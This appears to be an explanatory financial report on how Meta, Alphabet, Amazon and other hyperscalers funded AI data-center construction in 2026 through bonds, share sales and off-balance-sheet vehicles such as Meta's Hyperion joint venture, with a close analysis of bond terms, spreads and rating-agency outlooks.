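# How Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Financed AI Data Centers in 2026, and Who Bears the Risk

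## Why companies with large profits began to borrow for data centers

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers, which store data and run software for other businesses and the public. The five discussed here are the American companies Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and Oracle. In recent years they have been building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), which need very large numbers of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Their combined capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, was $154 billion in 2023. It rose to $416 billion in 2025, and in July 2026 analysts expected $777 billion for the full year, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

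For a long time the hyperscalers paid for data centers mostly from their earnings. Strong cash flows limited their need to borrow until 2026, according to the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, as summarized in Chinese in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). In 2026 Amazon and Alphabet spent more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. They raised the difference from outside investors, as Meta and Oracle also did, and some of the bonds will not fall due until the 2060s. If demand for AI computing disappoints, the terms of each deal will determine whether lenders, shareholders or the owners of the buildings lose money.

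### Large profits, negative cash flow

Buying equipment reduces a company's cash immediately but its profit only gradually, because accountants spread the price over the years the equipment is used. A company that buys $6 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years spends $6 billion at once, but its yearly profit falls by only $1 billion. Free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus capital expenditure, includes the whole purchase in the period when the company pays for it. A company that builds much more each year than the year before can therefore report good profits and still lack the cash to pay for what it builds.

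Alphabet made a net profit of $26.2 billion between July and September 2026, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, or 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its operations produced about $42.3 billion, so free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. The capital spending was a record (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Analysts had expected a shortfall of only $2.7 billion (凤凰网, 2026, *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧*). It was Alphabet's second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*).

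In the same quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, together more than four times the shortfall. Rijo calculates that the company still had to spend $63 billion to $73 billion between October and December to reach its 2026 plan of $195 billion to $205 billion. If operations bring in no more than they did over the summer, the shortfall for those three months would be $21 billion to $31 billion. Alphabet expects capital spending of more than $300 billion in 2027.

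Amazon's headline cash figures cover rolling twelve-month periods, so they are not directly comparable with Alphabet's single quarter. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, 29% more than in the year before. Its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon therefore spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives.

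Most of the decline happened in the summer of 2026. For the year to June, Amazon (2026) had reported an outflow of just $7.6 billion. The year to September replaces the summer quarter of 2025 with that of 2026, when operating cash was about $7 billion higher but net purchases were almost $42 billion higher. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of the earnings call, put capital spending for the quarter at $75.9 billion.

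Amazon's business was still strong, with a record operating margin of 13.9% that quarter. Another reason net profit is a poor guide to cash is that it includes changes in the value of stakes in other companies. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter, a figure that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. Amazon cannot spend such paper gains on chips until it sells the stake. Over the summer, losses on Alphabet's SpaceX and Anthropic holdings reduced its earnings per share from $2.67 to $2.12, according to 정's figures.

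Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied data on ten large US technology companies from 2018 to early 2026, before Alphabet's two negative quarters. They found that data center builders had come to rely more on debt because their AI investment had nearly caught up with their operating cash flow, while chipmakers still paid for their expansion with internal funds, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

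Managers keep spending because customers are buying. Sales at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud unit, grew 39.3% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, and Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company still expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Amazon Web Services also had a $578 billion backlog of orders, according to 鲍. On this view, Amazon borrows mainly because it must pay for chips and buildings before customers pay to use them.

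The length of the wait is much less certain. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Brill heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, which may hold these companies' bonds, and the forecast assumes that capital spending will grow more slowly. So far, spending plans have increased instead. Amazon planned at the start of the year to spend $200 billion, raised that figure by a tenth in July, and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Shareholders showed some impatience in October, when Amazon's stock fell 7% in after-hours trading on its results and Alphabet's fell more than 10%.

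### Four ways to raise the money

A bond is a loan that a borrower divides into tradable pieces and sells to investors. Its yield is the yearly return an investor earns at the current price. Investors compare that yield with what a safe borrower, usually the US government, pays over a similar period. The difference is the spread, which they quote in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

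Suppose a ten-year government bond yields 5.00%, and a hyperscaler sells $1 billion of ten-year bonds at 5.80%, a spread of 80 basis points. The company pays $58 million a year in interest, $8 million more than a government would. Now suppose the hyperscaler and some outside investors set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one data center and borrows the $1 billion against it. The vehicle has one building and one tenant, so its lenders want 7.00%, a spread of 200 basis points. Interest is now $70 million a year. The hyperscaler, as the tenant, covers the extra $12 million through its rent, and in return the loan stays off its balance sheet.

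Both borrowers in the example could be investment grade, meaning that a rating agency rates them BBB- or higher and sees a relatively low risk of default. The rating matters because many insurers and pension funds hold little debt below that line. Market prices in the autumn of 2026 were close to those in the example. Brill put investment-grade spreads in the high 70s of basis points. *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026) reports yields as high as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds that US data-center developers sold to finance projects.

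Public bonds draw on the widest pool of lenders, including insurers, pension funds and mutual funds. Holders of an ordinary corporate bond have no claim on any particular building, but the company must pay them and its other unsecured lenders before shareholders get anything. The company reports the whole amount as debt on its balance sheet.

Private credit consists of loans that borrowers negotiate directly with funds, insurers and other nonbank lenders. The lenders often take chips or buildings as collateral, which gives them first claim on the proceeds if those assets are sold. The debt appears on the balance sheet of the company that signed the loan, which may be a small developer rather than the hyperscaler that uses the computers.

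When a company sells new shares, stock investors supply the money with no promise of getting it back, and their claims rank behind those of every lender. The sale adds cash and shareholders' equity to the balance sheet but no debt. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each now owns a smaller part of the company.

A hyperscaler can also lease the building from a separate company like the one in the example. Outside investors put in part of the money as owners, and the company borrows the rest through bonds or private loans. The hyperscaler's rent goes first to the lenders and then to the owners. The hyperscaler records a liability for the lease only once it can use the building. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to its accounts. Commitments outside the balance sheet have become large. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026)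 reports that the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of leases not yet begun, guarantees and purchase commitments at seven technology companies.

### How much the sector borrowed

The Federal Reserve, which has the broadest official count of the debt, found that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. The Fed put the public debt still outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion.

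On October 29, Bloomberg reported a much lower number, nearly $368 billion of bonds sold by cloud companies and data-center developers since January, more than six times as much as a year before. Even so, that came to about a third of the growth in borrowing by all companies, banks and governments worldwide, whose bond sales had reached a record $6.61 trillion. Other counts of this data-center borrowing are even lower.

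| Count | Amount in 2026 | Borrowers | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | more than $680 billion | any issuer of debt for advanced computing | October 28 |
| Bloomberg, in 董 | nearly $368 billion | cloud companies and data-center developers | October 29 |
| Invesco, in Brill | about $229 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | late November |
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | $132 billion | the five hyperscalers | July 31 |

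Much of the difference between these totals comes from which borrowers they count. Brill's figures, added up here across companies and currencies, cover debt that four hyperscalers issued themselves but not borrowing by special purpose vehicles. Microsoft issued no debt this year. Bloomberg also counts developers that build data centers and rent them out. The Fed counts borrowing by its purpose, so its total can include any company that borrows for advanced computing.

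The totals also depend on which markets they include. The Fed counts public deals and securities sold under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets large institutions trade securities not registered for public sale. It leaves out Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a borrower arranges privately with a small number of investors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Much private credit takes that form, so even the largest number in the table is incomplete. Counting only dollar bonds would also leave out about $71 billion of Brill's total, nearly a third of what the four companies sold.

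Cut-off dates explain only some of the differences between these totals. The Fed and Bloomberg stopped counting a day apart, so the $300 billion gap between them must come from what each included. Vanguard's early cut-off lowers its total, and neither October count includes the bonds Meta sold in November.

Subtracting Bloomberg's number from the Fed's is not a safe way to estimate riskier, high-yield debt, because Bloomberg's number may already include some of it. EconoTimes describes a total of about $368 billion as investment-grade issuance and gives $570 billion to $680 billion for broader measures that include high-yield bonds. But 董 places Bloomberg's $368 billion within a worldwide total that includes both investment-grade and junk bonds, and does not say that the $368 billion is limited to investment-grade debt.

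Vanguard found that the five hyperscalers accounted for 11% of US investment-grade bond supply. The Fed's figure is 31%, but it excludes banks and other financial companies, which issue many bonds, and includes many more technology borrowers. Vanguard's narrower measure also shows a clear increase, from $20.1 billion of bonds sold by the five companies in 2024 to $93.3 billion in 2025. They passed the 2025 total within the first seven months of 2026.

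The debt looks less alarming when compared with the borrowers' earnings. Brill calculates that the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) has grown by $323 billion. This comparison is a fair sign that they can pay the interest, but a weaker guide to how much more they will need to borrow, because EBITDA leaves out the capital expenditure that created the funding gap.

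## Meta's November 2026 bonds, with repayment as late as 2065

Meta raised about $25 billion from bond investors in two days in November 2026. It sold $15 billion of dollar bonds on November 3 and €9 billion of bonds, its first in euros, on November 4. The total was roughly $5 billion more than the planned $20 billion reported in *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

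Meta had reported negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion for the third quarter and expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Meta also planned to sell up to $97.5 billion of new shares. *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026) reports that three weeks before the euro sale closed, Meta's chief financial officer told analysts the company had no specific financing plans to announce.

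### The terms of the two sales

The dollar bonds came in five parts, with terms of 5 to 30 years and fixed annual interest rates. Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) cites Meta's filing for the first two parts, which were $3.25 billion due in 2031 at 5.85% and $3.25 billion due in 2033 at 6.25%. The other three parts raised $8.5 billion. They include notes due in 2046 at 7.35% and notes due in 2056, which Meta sold at a yield 2.2 percentage points above that of US government bonds. Yields across the sale ran from 5.85% to 7.5%, according to DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026). A program wrote that brief, but its lower figure matches the filing.

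The euro bonds came in six parts. Rijo took the amounts, coupons and prices below from Meta's filings, and the yearly interest is calculated from them.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Price, % of face value | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | €1.75 billion | 4.300% | 99.914 | €75 million |
| 2033 | €1.25 billion | 4.650% | 99.977 | €58 million |
| 2035 | €1.00 billion | 4.900% | 99.803 | €49 million |
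| 2038 | €1.75 billion | 5.400% | 99.774 | €95 million |
| 2044 | €1.75 billion | 6.050% | 99.988 | €106 million |
| 2065 | €1.50 billion | 6.400% | 99.446 | €96 million |

Meta received €8.96 billion after the banks took fees of €19.5 million. It will pay about €479 million of interest a year at first, an average of 5.32%. Rijo calculates that Meta will pay roughly €7.8 billion in interest over the life of the notes if it redeems none early. Almost half of that, about €3.7 billion, is for the 2065 notes, on which Meta must also repay €1.5 billion of principal.

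Investors in the euro market usually measure spreads against the mid-swap rate instead of a government bond. The mid-swap rate is the fixed interest rate that banks agree to exchange for a floating one over the same period as the bond. Meta's spread was 103 basis points on the 2031 notes, 135 on the 2033 notes, 263 on the 2044 notes and 333 on the 2065 notes, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*.

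On notes due in 2031, Meta pays 4.3% in euros and 5.85% in dollars, but the lower coupon does not mean that borrowing in euros was cheaper. Interest rates are generally lower in euros, and a company that needs dollars must also pay to convert the money and protect itself against exchange-rate changes. 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026) reports that the euro bonds cost Meta 15 to 20 basis points more than the dollar bonds at short and medium terms, and nearly 100 more at the long end. Since the euro coupons are lower, that comparison must leave out the general difference in interest rates between the two currencies. Meta therefore paid extra to reach a new group of lenders.

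### How much the price of borrowing rose

Meta had already sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and $25 billion in April 2026. Its 30-year notes are the easiest to compare across the three sales, because each sale included that term or one close to it.

| Sale | Amount | Peak orders | Orders per dollar sold | 30-year spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 | 98 basis points |
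| April 2026 | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 | about 130 basis points |
| November 2026 | $15 billion | $58 billion | 3.9 | 220 basis points |

The 2025 spread comes from Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), which set out the final terms for investors. The order figures for that sale come from *Origination*, a bond-market report. The later figures come from 金融界, which reports that the November spread was nearly 0.9 percentage points higher than in April.

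Meta's spread more than doubled in a year, while orders per dollar of bonds hardly changed. Its total borrowing cost rose by more than the spread because the US government's yield also rose. In October 2025 the 30-year notes yielded 5.637%, of which 4.657 points was the government's yield. The 7.5% yield in November 2026 may be for the 30-year notes, since the longest notes usually pay the most. If so, the government's yield had risen to about 5.3%, and about two-thirds of the increase of almost 1.9 points in Meta's yield came from investors demanding more to lend to Meta, with the other third from a general rise in interest rates.

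The increase was large at shorter terms too. Meta's five-year notes carried a coupon of 4.2% in October 2025 and 5.85% in November 2026. The coupon rose from 4.6% to 6.25% on seven-year notes, and from 5.5% to 7.35% on twenty-year notes. The increase on the twenty-year notes adds $18.5 million of interest a year until 2046 for every $1 billion borrowed.

Other technology companies also paid high interest rates in the same weeks, though rates differed widely between companies. Oracle sold $10 billion of notes on November 2. Their coupons ranged from 7.000% to 8.650%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026), and their maturities from 2029 to 2046, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价* (2026). Even the lowest rate on Oracle's notes was higher than the rate on Meta's 2031 or 2033 notes. 东方财富网 reports that Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds about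 a week before Meta's euro sale, although Brill's total for 2026 includes no Microsoft debt.

Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all sold notes due in 2046, with coupons of 6.15%, 7.35% and 8.65% respectively. Meta's coupon is only slightly closer to Microsoft's than to Oracle's, a surprisingly poor result given Meta's and Oracle's credit ratings. S&P Global Ratings rates Meta AA- and Oracle BBB-, which is six steps lower and the last step before junk. 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026) lists Oracle's other ratings as Baa2 from Moody's and BBB from Fitch. The companies sold their notes on different days, which may account for a small part of the gaps.

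The closest comparison in euros is with Alphabet, which sold €6 billion of bonds two days before Meta. Ehsan matched each Meta note with the Alphabet note nearest to it in maturity, leaving out the 2065 notes because Alphabet had none like them. Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide. The full yields differed less, at 1.07 to 1.14 times Alphabet's, because both companies pay the spread on top of the same benchmark rate. For instance, Meta pays 5.426% on notes due in 2038, while Alphabet pays 4.894% on notes due in 2039, a difference of about €5.3 million a year on each €1 billion.

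Meta's spread exceeded Alphabet's by 45 basis points at about six years and by 78 at about eighteen. Ehsan suggests that lenders charge the most for the years when the returns on AI are hardest to forecast, but the figures only weakly support this. Meta's spread was 1.5 times Alphabet's at six years and 1.42 times at eighteen, so lenders did not treat Meta as riskier relative to Alphabet at the longer maturity. Some of the gap may also exist because Meta was new to euro investors.

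### Why a full order book did not make the bonds cheap

Meta's euro sale attracted €53 billion of orders, the most for any corporate bond sale in Europe. The previous record was €31 billion, set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016. Meta had to pay more than Alphabet even though investors ordered nearly six times the amount of bonds Meta sold. Alphabet's €6 billion sale drew just over €17 billion of orders.

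The banks running a bond sale first announce a rough spread, known as price guidance, and investors reply with the amounts they would like to buy. If orders are plentiful, the banks lower the spread, and some investors may reduce or withdraw their orders. The banks then set the final terms and divide the bonds among the remaining investors. An order book therefore measures demand at the yield on offer, but doesn't show how many of the same investors would have bought at a much lower yield.

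Meta's first guidance offered high spreads over the benchmark, about 140 basis points on the shortest euro notes and 370 on the longest. It was able to cut both by 37 basis points, and it cut the spread on the 30-year dollar notes by about 30. After those cuts, Meta still offered 135 basis points on its 2033 euro notes, while Alphabet had offered 90 on similar ones. Many investors will want a bond from a highly rated company with a spread 50% higher than its closest rival's.

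Alex Temple, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, gave much the same explanation, 东方财富网 reports. Temple thought the bonds were so cheap for their credit rating that it was hard to stay out of the sale, but that Meta's need for money in the coming year was still a reason for caution.

Large order books also overstate how much investors want to buy. A fund that wants €10 million of bonds and expects to receive a sixth of its order may ask for €60 million. If others do the same, €53 billion of orders could come from investors who want far less. Outsiders can't know how much investors inflate their orders, but they probably do it more when everyone expects a popular sale.

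Meta also paid a high price to borrow because investors expected many more bonds. A borrower that plans to sell more bonds later usually has to offer a higher yield to persuade investors to buy now. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet together raised nearly $67 billion in little more than a week. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the large cloud companies and their newer, smaller competitors to invest almost $4.5 trillion over the next three years, according to 金融界, which also reports that demand for AI bonds had weakened since April. The research firm CreditSights saw the euro sale as a chance for euro-area investors to diversify their technology holdings, but advised them to hold some money back because later sales might offer better prices.

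### Interest-rate risk, and why some investors want long bonds

A fixed coupon keeps a lender's income steady, but the bond's price can still change. Suppose that soon after the sale, similar new notes pay 7.4% instead of 6.4%. Someone who holds €1,000 of Meta's 2065 notes still collects €64 a year, while €1,000 of the new notes pays €74. Other investors will buy the old notes only at a discount that makes up for the €10 a year difference.

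The discount depends on how many years the holder goes without the €10. The present value of €1 a year for *n* years, at a yearly yield *y*, is (1 − (1 + *y*)^−*n*) / *y*, which is about 12.6 for 38 years at 7.4%. The lost income is therefore worth about €126 today, and the price of the notes falls by about 13%, to €874. For a five-year dollar note with a 5.85% coupon, the same one-point rise in yields costs the holder $10 a year for only five years. That is worth about $41 today, so the price falls by about 4%.

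Buyers of Meta's earlier bonds have already faced a larger rise in yield than this. The 30-year notes of October 2025 have a coupon of 5.625% and sold for about face value. At a yield of 7.5%, about the most that the new dollar notes offered, they would be worth roughly 78 cents on the dollar. Owners who sold would lose more than a fifth of their money, even though Meta had paid everything it owed. Much of that loss would come from the wider spread, so a bond fund that protects itself against changes in government yields is still exposed to changes in investors' view of Meta.

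Insurers and pension funds are the natural buyers of such long bonds, because they have promised to make payments decades from now. A pension fund that must pay €1 million in 38 years needs to set aside about €95,000 today if it can earn 6.4% a year. If yields fall by a percentage point and it can earn only 5.4%, it needs about €136,000. Long bonds rise in price when yields fall, so holding them helps the fund make up the difference. The euro notes come in minimum amounts of €100,000, which keeps most private savers out.

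If the fund held its €95,000 in 2065 notes, it would have about €110,000 after the fall in yields. In five-year notes, it would have only about €99,000, and it would have to reinvest in 2031 at the rate then available. When yields rise, the long notes lose more, but the fund also needs less money to keep its promise. The market price matters less to a fund that never has to sell than to an investor who may need the cash next year.

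Long-term lenders also care whether the borrower can pay them off early when interest rates fall. Under the terms of the October 2025 sale, Meta may redeem its dollar notes due in 2065 at any time, but until six months before they fall due, it must pay holders a "make-whole" price. In a standard clause of this kind, that price is the greater of face value and the value of the remaining payments, discounted at a government bond's yield plus a small margin. The margin for these notes is 20 basis points. The low discount rate makes the price high, so Meta would seldom save money by redeeming the notes, and lenders can count on either the income or fair payment for losing it.

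None of this protects them if Meta gets into financial difficulty. An insurer that buys the 2065 notes to match its promises takes on 38 years of uncertainty about Meta's ability to pay. The wider spread at long maturities compensates investors for that uncertainty as well as for the risk that the notes' price will fall.

### Does 39-year debt suit chips that wear out in a few years?

More than half of the €9 billion in euro notes is due in 2038 or later, and the last notes fall due more than 38 years after the sale. AI chips lose most of their usefulness within a few years, so Meta seems to be buying equipment with debt that it will still be repaying long after the equipment is obsolete.

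These are ordinary corporate bonds. Meta will repay them from its company-wide income, most of which comes from advertising, so the age of its chips does not directly affect the lenders. Meta (2022) described the bonds in an earlier sale as senior unsecured notes, and it also sold its 2025 and 2026 bonds as senior notes. 东方财富网 reports that the money from the euro bonds is for general corporate purposes, although a bank's memo to investors, cited by Rijo via Reuters, mentions AI infrastructure. In practice, Meta pools the money with the rest of its cash, so nobody can trace it to particular machines.

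Meta can easily pay the interest. Coupons on the two November sales total about $1.5 billion a year, if the rates on the three longer dollar parts are between 6.25% and 7.5%. That is less than three days of sales at the rate of the last quarter of 2025, when Meta's revenue was $59.9 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)*. Ehsan puts revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 26%.

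That addresses the fear of an early default more than the objection itself. Meta might, for example, spend the €1.5 billion from the 2065 notes entirely on chips that last five years. Interest over those five years would be €480 million. If the chips bring in at least €1.98 billion after running costs over the same period, Meta can cover the interest, recover the €1.5 billion and spend it on the next generation of chips, and the long maturity does no harm. If they bring in much less, the advertising business has to make up the difference. Meta will then owe €96 million a year until 2065, and the €1.5 billion at the end, for chips it discarded in 2031.

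The long maturity protects Meta from having to refinance at a bad time. If it had financed the same chips with five-year notes, it would have to repay or replace them in 2031, possibly during a slump in AI spending, when lenders might ask for far more than 6.4%. By borrowing until 2065, Meta passes that risk to its lenders. They receive a higher coupon in return, but the coupon stays the same however well the AI business does, so most of the gain from a successful investment goes to shareholders.

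A claim on all of Meta is also worth less when more lenders share it. The company had total debt of $83.67 billion at the end of September, according to Reuters, and the November sales raised it to about $109 billion. Meta has also signed large leases for data centers, and it pays the rent from the same income as the bond interest. The objection therefore gives little reason to expect Meta to fail to pay in the next few years, but it matters more for holders of the longest notes. They depend on Meta replacing its chips repeatedly, at a profit, for almost four decades without borrowing too much.

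### What the rating agencies expect

On October 30, four days before the dollar sale, S&P kept Meta's rating at AA- but changed the outlook from stable to negative. A negative outlook means that S&P may lower the rating within about two years, though Prokerala's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains that a cut is not necessarily close. AA- is the fourth-highest rating, and a one-step cut would still leave Meta well inside investment grade.

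S&P forecasts that Meta's free cash flow will be minus $39 billion in 2026 and minus $71 billion in 2027. It expects capital expenditure to reach $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027. Tuoi Tre News reports that free cash flow could stay negative beyond 2028, and that S&P expects Meta to cover the 2028 shortfall entirely with debt. The 2026 and 2027 shortfalls total $110 billion, not much more than the $97.5 billion Meta might raise from new shares.

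S&P's limit for an AA- rating is leverage of 1.0, meaning debt equal to about one year of earnings. Meta's leverage was only about 0.1 in 2025 but could pass 1.0 as early as 2027. S&P attributes the increase so far mainly to Meta leasing data centers instead of borrowing to build them, so leases already count against Meta's rating.

S&P singled out Meta because it worries, in particular, that Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from AI. It also cannot tell when the new revenue will exceed the rising costs, and it has become less confident that Meta will cut its spending if the returns disappoint. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company "respectfully" disagreed about its ability to make money from AI and saw significant opportunities in products and business. Negative cash flow alone cannot explain S&P's concern. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment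 To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) predicted negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six of the largest hyperscalers, a group in which it includes SpaceX. One of the six, Alphabet, still has a higher rating than Meta, AA+ with a stable outlook.

Moody's is less concerned than S&P. It rated the new bonds Aa3, the equivalent of AA-, with a stable outlook. Reuters reports that Moody's expects Meta to keep its financial policies conservative and continue to hold more cash than debt. Early in 2026, Moody's already expected Meta to have little or no free cash flow for two years, according to Insider Monkey, but the agency also forecast revenue growth of more than 20% in 2026 and 18% in 2027, about twice the rate of digital advertising as a whole. The two agencies agree that advertising is paying for the AI expansion today, but they differ on how long Meta will keep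 spending more than it earns. The 2065 notes will still have more than 35 years to run when S&P's forecasts end.

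## Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana and how its debt stays off the balance sheet

In October 2025, two weeks before Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds, another company borrowed $27.3 billion to build Hyperion, a data center campus for Meta in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta will rent the whole site and has promised to cover a fall in the site's value if it moves out. None of the $27.3 billion appears as debt on Meta's balance sheet.

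### Who put in the money

Meta was already building Hyperion when it brought in Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specializes in private credit. Funds that Blue Owl manages own 80% of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta owns the other 20%, according to Meta (2025). The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, not including AI chips. The Blue Owl funds pay about $21.6 billion of this and Meta pays about $5.4 billion, in proportion to their ownership.

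The Blue Owl funds hold their 80% stake through a special purpose vehicle named Beignet Investor. Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion by selling the bonds, and its owners added about $2.5 billion of their own money, according to InforCapital. The total of nearly $30 billion is about $8 billion more than the funds' share of the building costs. Most of the extra probably goes toward interest, since the bonds cost Beignet about $1.8 billion a year and Meta's leases do not begin until 2029.

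According to Milbank (2025), a law firm that worked on the sale, Beignet puts the bond investors' money into the joint venture. The venture pays the builders, and from 2029 Meta will pay rent to the venture. The venture will pass its income to its two owners, and Beignet will use its share to pay interest and repay the bonds.

Meta's own investment looks small beside these sums because Meta took about $3 billion of cash out of the venture at the start. It contributed land and half-finished buildings, and the Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion of cash. If that $7 billion paid for 80% of the venture, Meta's remaining 20% was worth $1.75 billion. Adding the $3 billion Meta took out, the property it contributed must have been valued at about $4.75 billion.

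Meta records its stake by the equity method, under which an investor that does not control a company shows only its share of that company's net worth, on a single line. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta reported a stake of $1.83 billion at the end of 2025 and $2.37 billion at the end of March 2026. The figure should approach $5.4 billion as Meta pays the rest of its share of construction. The $2.4 billion investment is much smaller than the $27 billion of debt partly because Meta has not yet paid its full share, and partly because Beignet, rather than Meta, issued the bonds.

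### The price of the bonds and who bought them

Beignet's notes pay 6.581% a year and mature in May 2049. S&P Global Ratings rated them A+, one step below Meta's rating, and explained its reasons in *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). The Information reported that Beignet sold the notes to large institutions under Rule 144A.

Funds run by the bond manager PIMCO were the biggest buyer of the notes, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025), PIMCO's law firm on the deal. They initially held about $18 billion, according to PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt*, which cites Bloomberg. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). InforCapital lists several of BlackRock's iShares exchange-traded funds among the holders. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy those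 funds, so some of the risk has reached ordinary savers.

Beignet's lenders received 225 basis points more than US government bonds paid, compared with 98 on the 30-year notes that Meta sold in its own name later that month. In *Study*, the investment blogger findvalue23 compares Beignet's coupon with the 5.44% on Meta's bonds due in 2053, a gap of roughly one percentage point, and estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years. That assumes Beignet repays no principal until 2049. If it repaid the principal in equal yearly installments from 2029, the extra cost would be nearer $3.8 billion.

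The first buyers paid face value for the notes, which within about a week traded above 110 cents on the dollar, giving PIMCO a paper profit of about $2 billion. At 110 cents, the notes yielded between 5.6% and 5.8%, depending on how quickly Beignet repays the principal. Meta's own 30-year notes yielded 5.64% that month. Investors had come to treat Beignet's debt as almost the same as Meta's, which suggests that Meta agreed to pay too much, since its rent must cover the notes' 6.581% interest rate.

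Prices have probably fallen since. If investors now demanded a 7.5% yield, the highest on Meta's dollar bonds in November 2026, Beignet's notes would be worth about 90 cents on the dollar.

### Why the lenders wanted a guarantee

Meta's four-year leases start in 2029, and Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. Rent for the first four years comes to about $12.31 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. If the rent stayed level and Beignet received 80% of it, Beignet would get almost $2.5 billion a year, which is very close to the annual payment needed to repay $27.3 billion at 6.581% interest over 20 years.

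Meta's rent therefore seems to be enough to repay the bonds by 2049 if Meta stays until then. If it leaves in 2033, after the first four years, Beignet will have repaid only about $3 billion and will still owe about $24 billion. Beignet would then depend on finding a new tenant or buyer for one of the largest data centers in the world, perhaps when Meta no longer wants it.

Meta addressed this fear with a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay some or all of the difference if the campus is worth less than a stated amount when Meta leaves. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), published a month before the sale.

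Meta also protects the lenders during construction. According to findvalue23, which cites S&P's analysis, Meta pays any costs above 105% of the budget, so the venture bears roughly the first $1.35 billion of an overrun and Meta pays the rest. If construction runs late, Meta still pays full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits.

A 20-year lease would have given lenders similar protection without a guarantee. US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI chips stay useful for only four to six, and the hyperscalers now want shorter terms with options to renew, according to Fortune (2026), citing a Moody's report. Landlords accept the short lease because it comes with a large guarantee. The combination also appeals to the tenant because US accounting rules treat a guarantee much more lightly than a long lease.

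### Who controls the venture

A company must consolidate any business it controls, adding all of that business's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. The majority owner usually has control. But votes can be a poor guide to who controls a company set up for a single purpose, because contracts may have settled most decisions in advance. Accountants call many such companies variable interest entities. A company that exists to own one data center is typically a variable interest entity, and everyone with a financial interest in it must check whether they have to consolidate it, according to IAS Plus.

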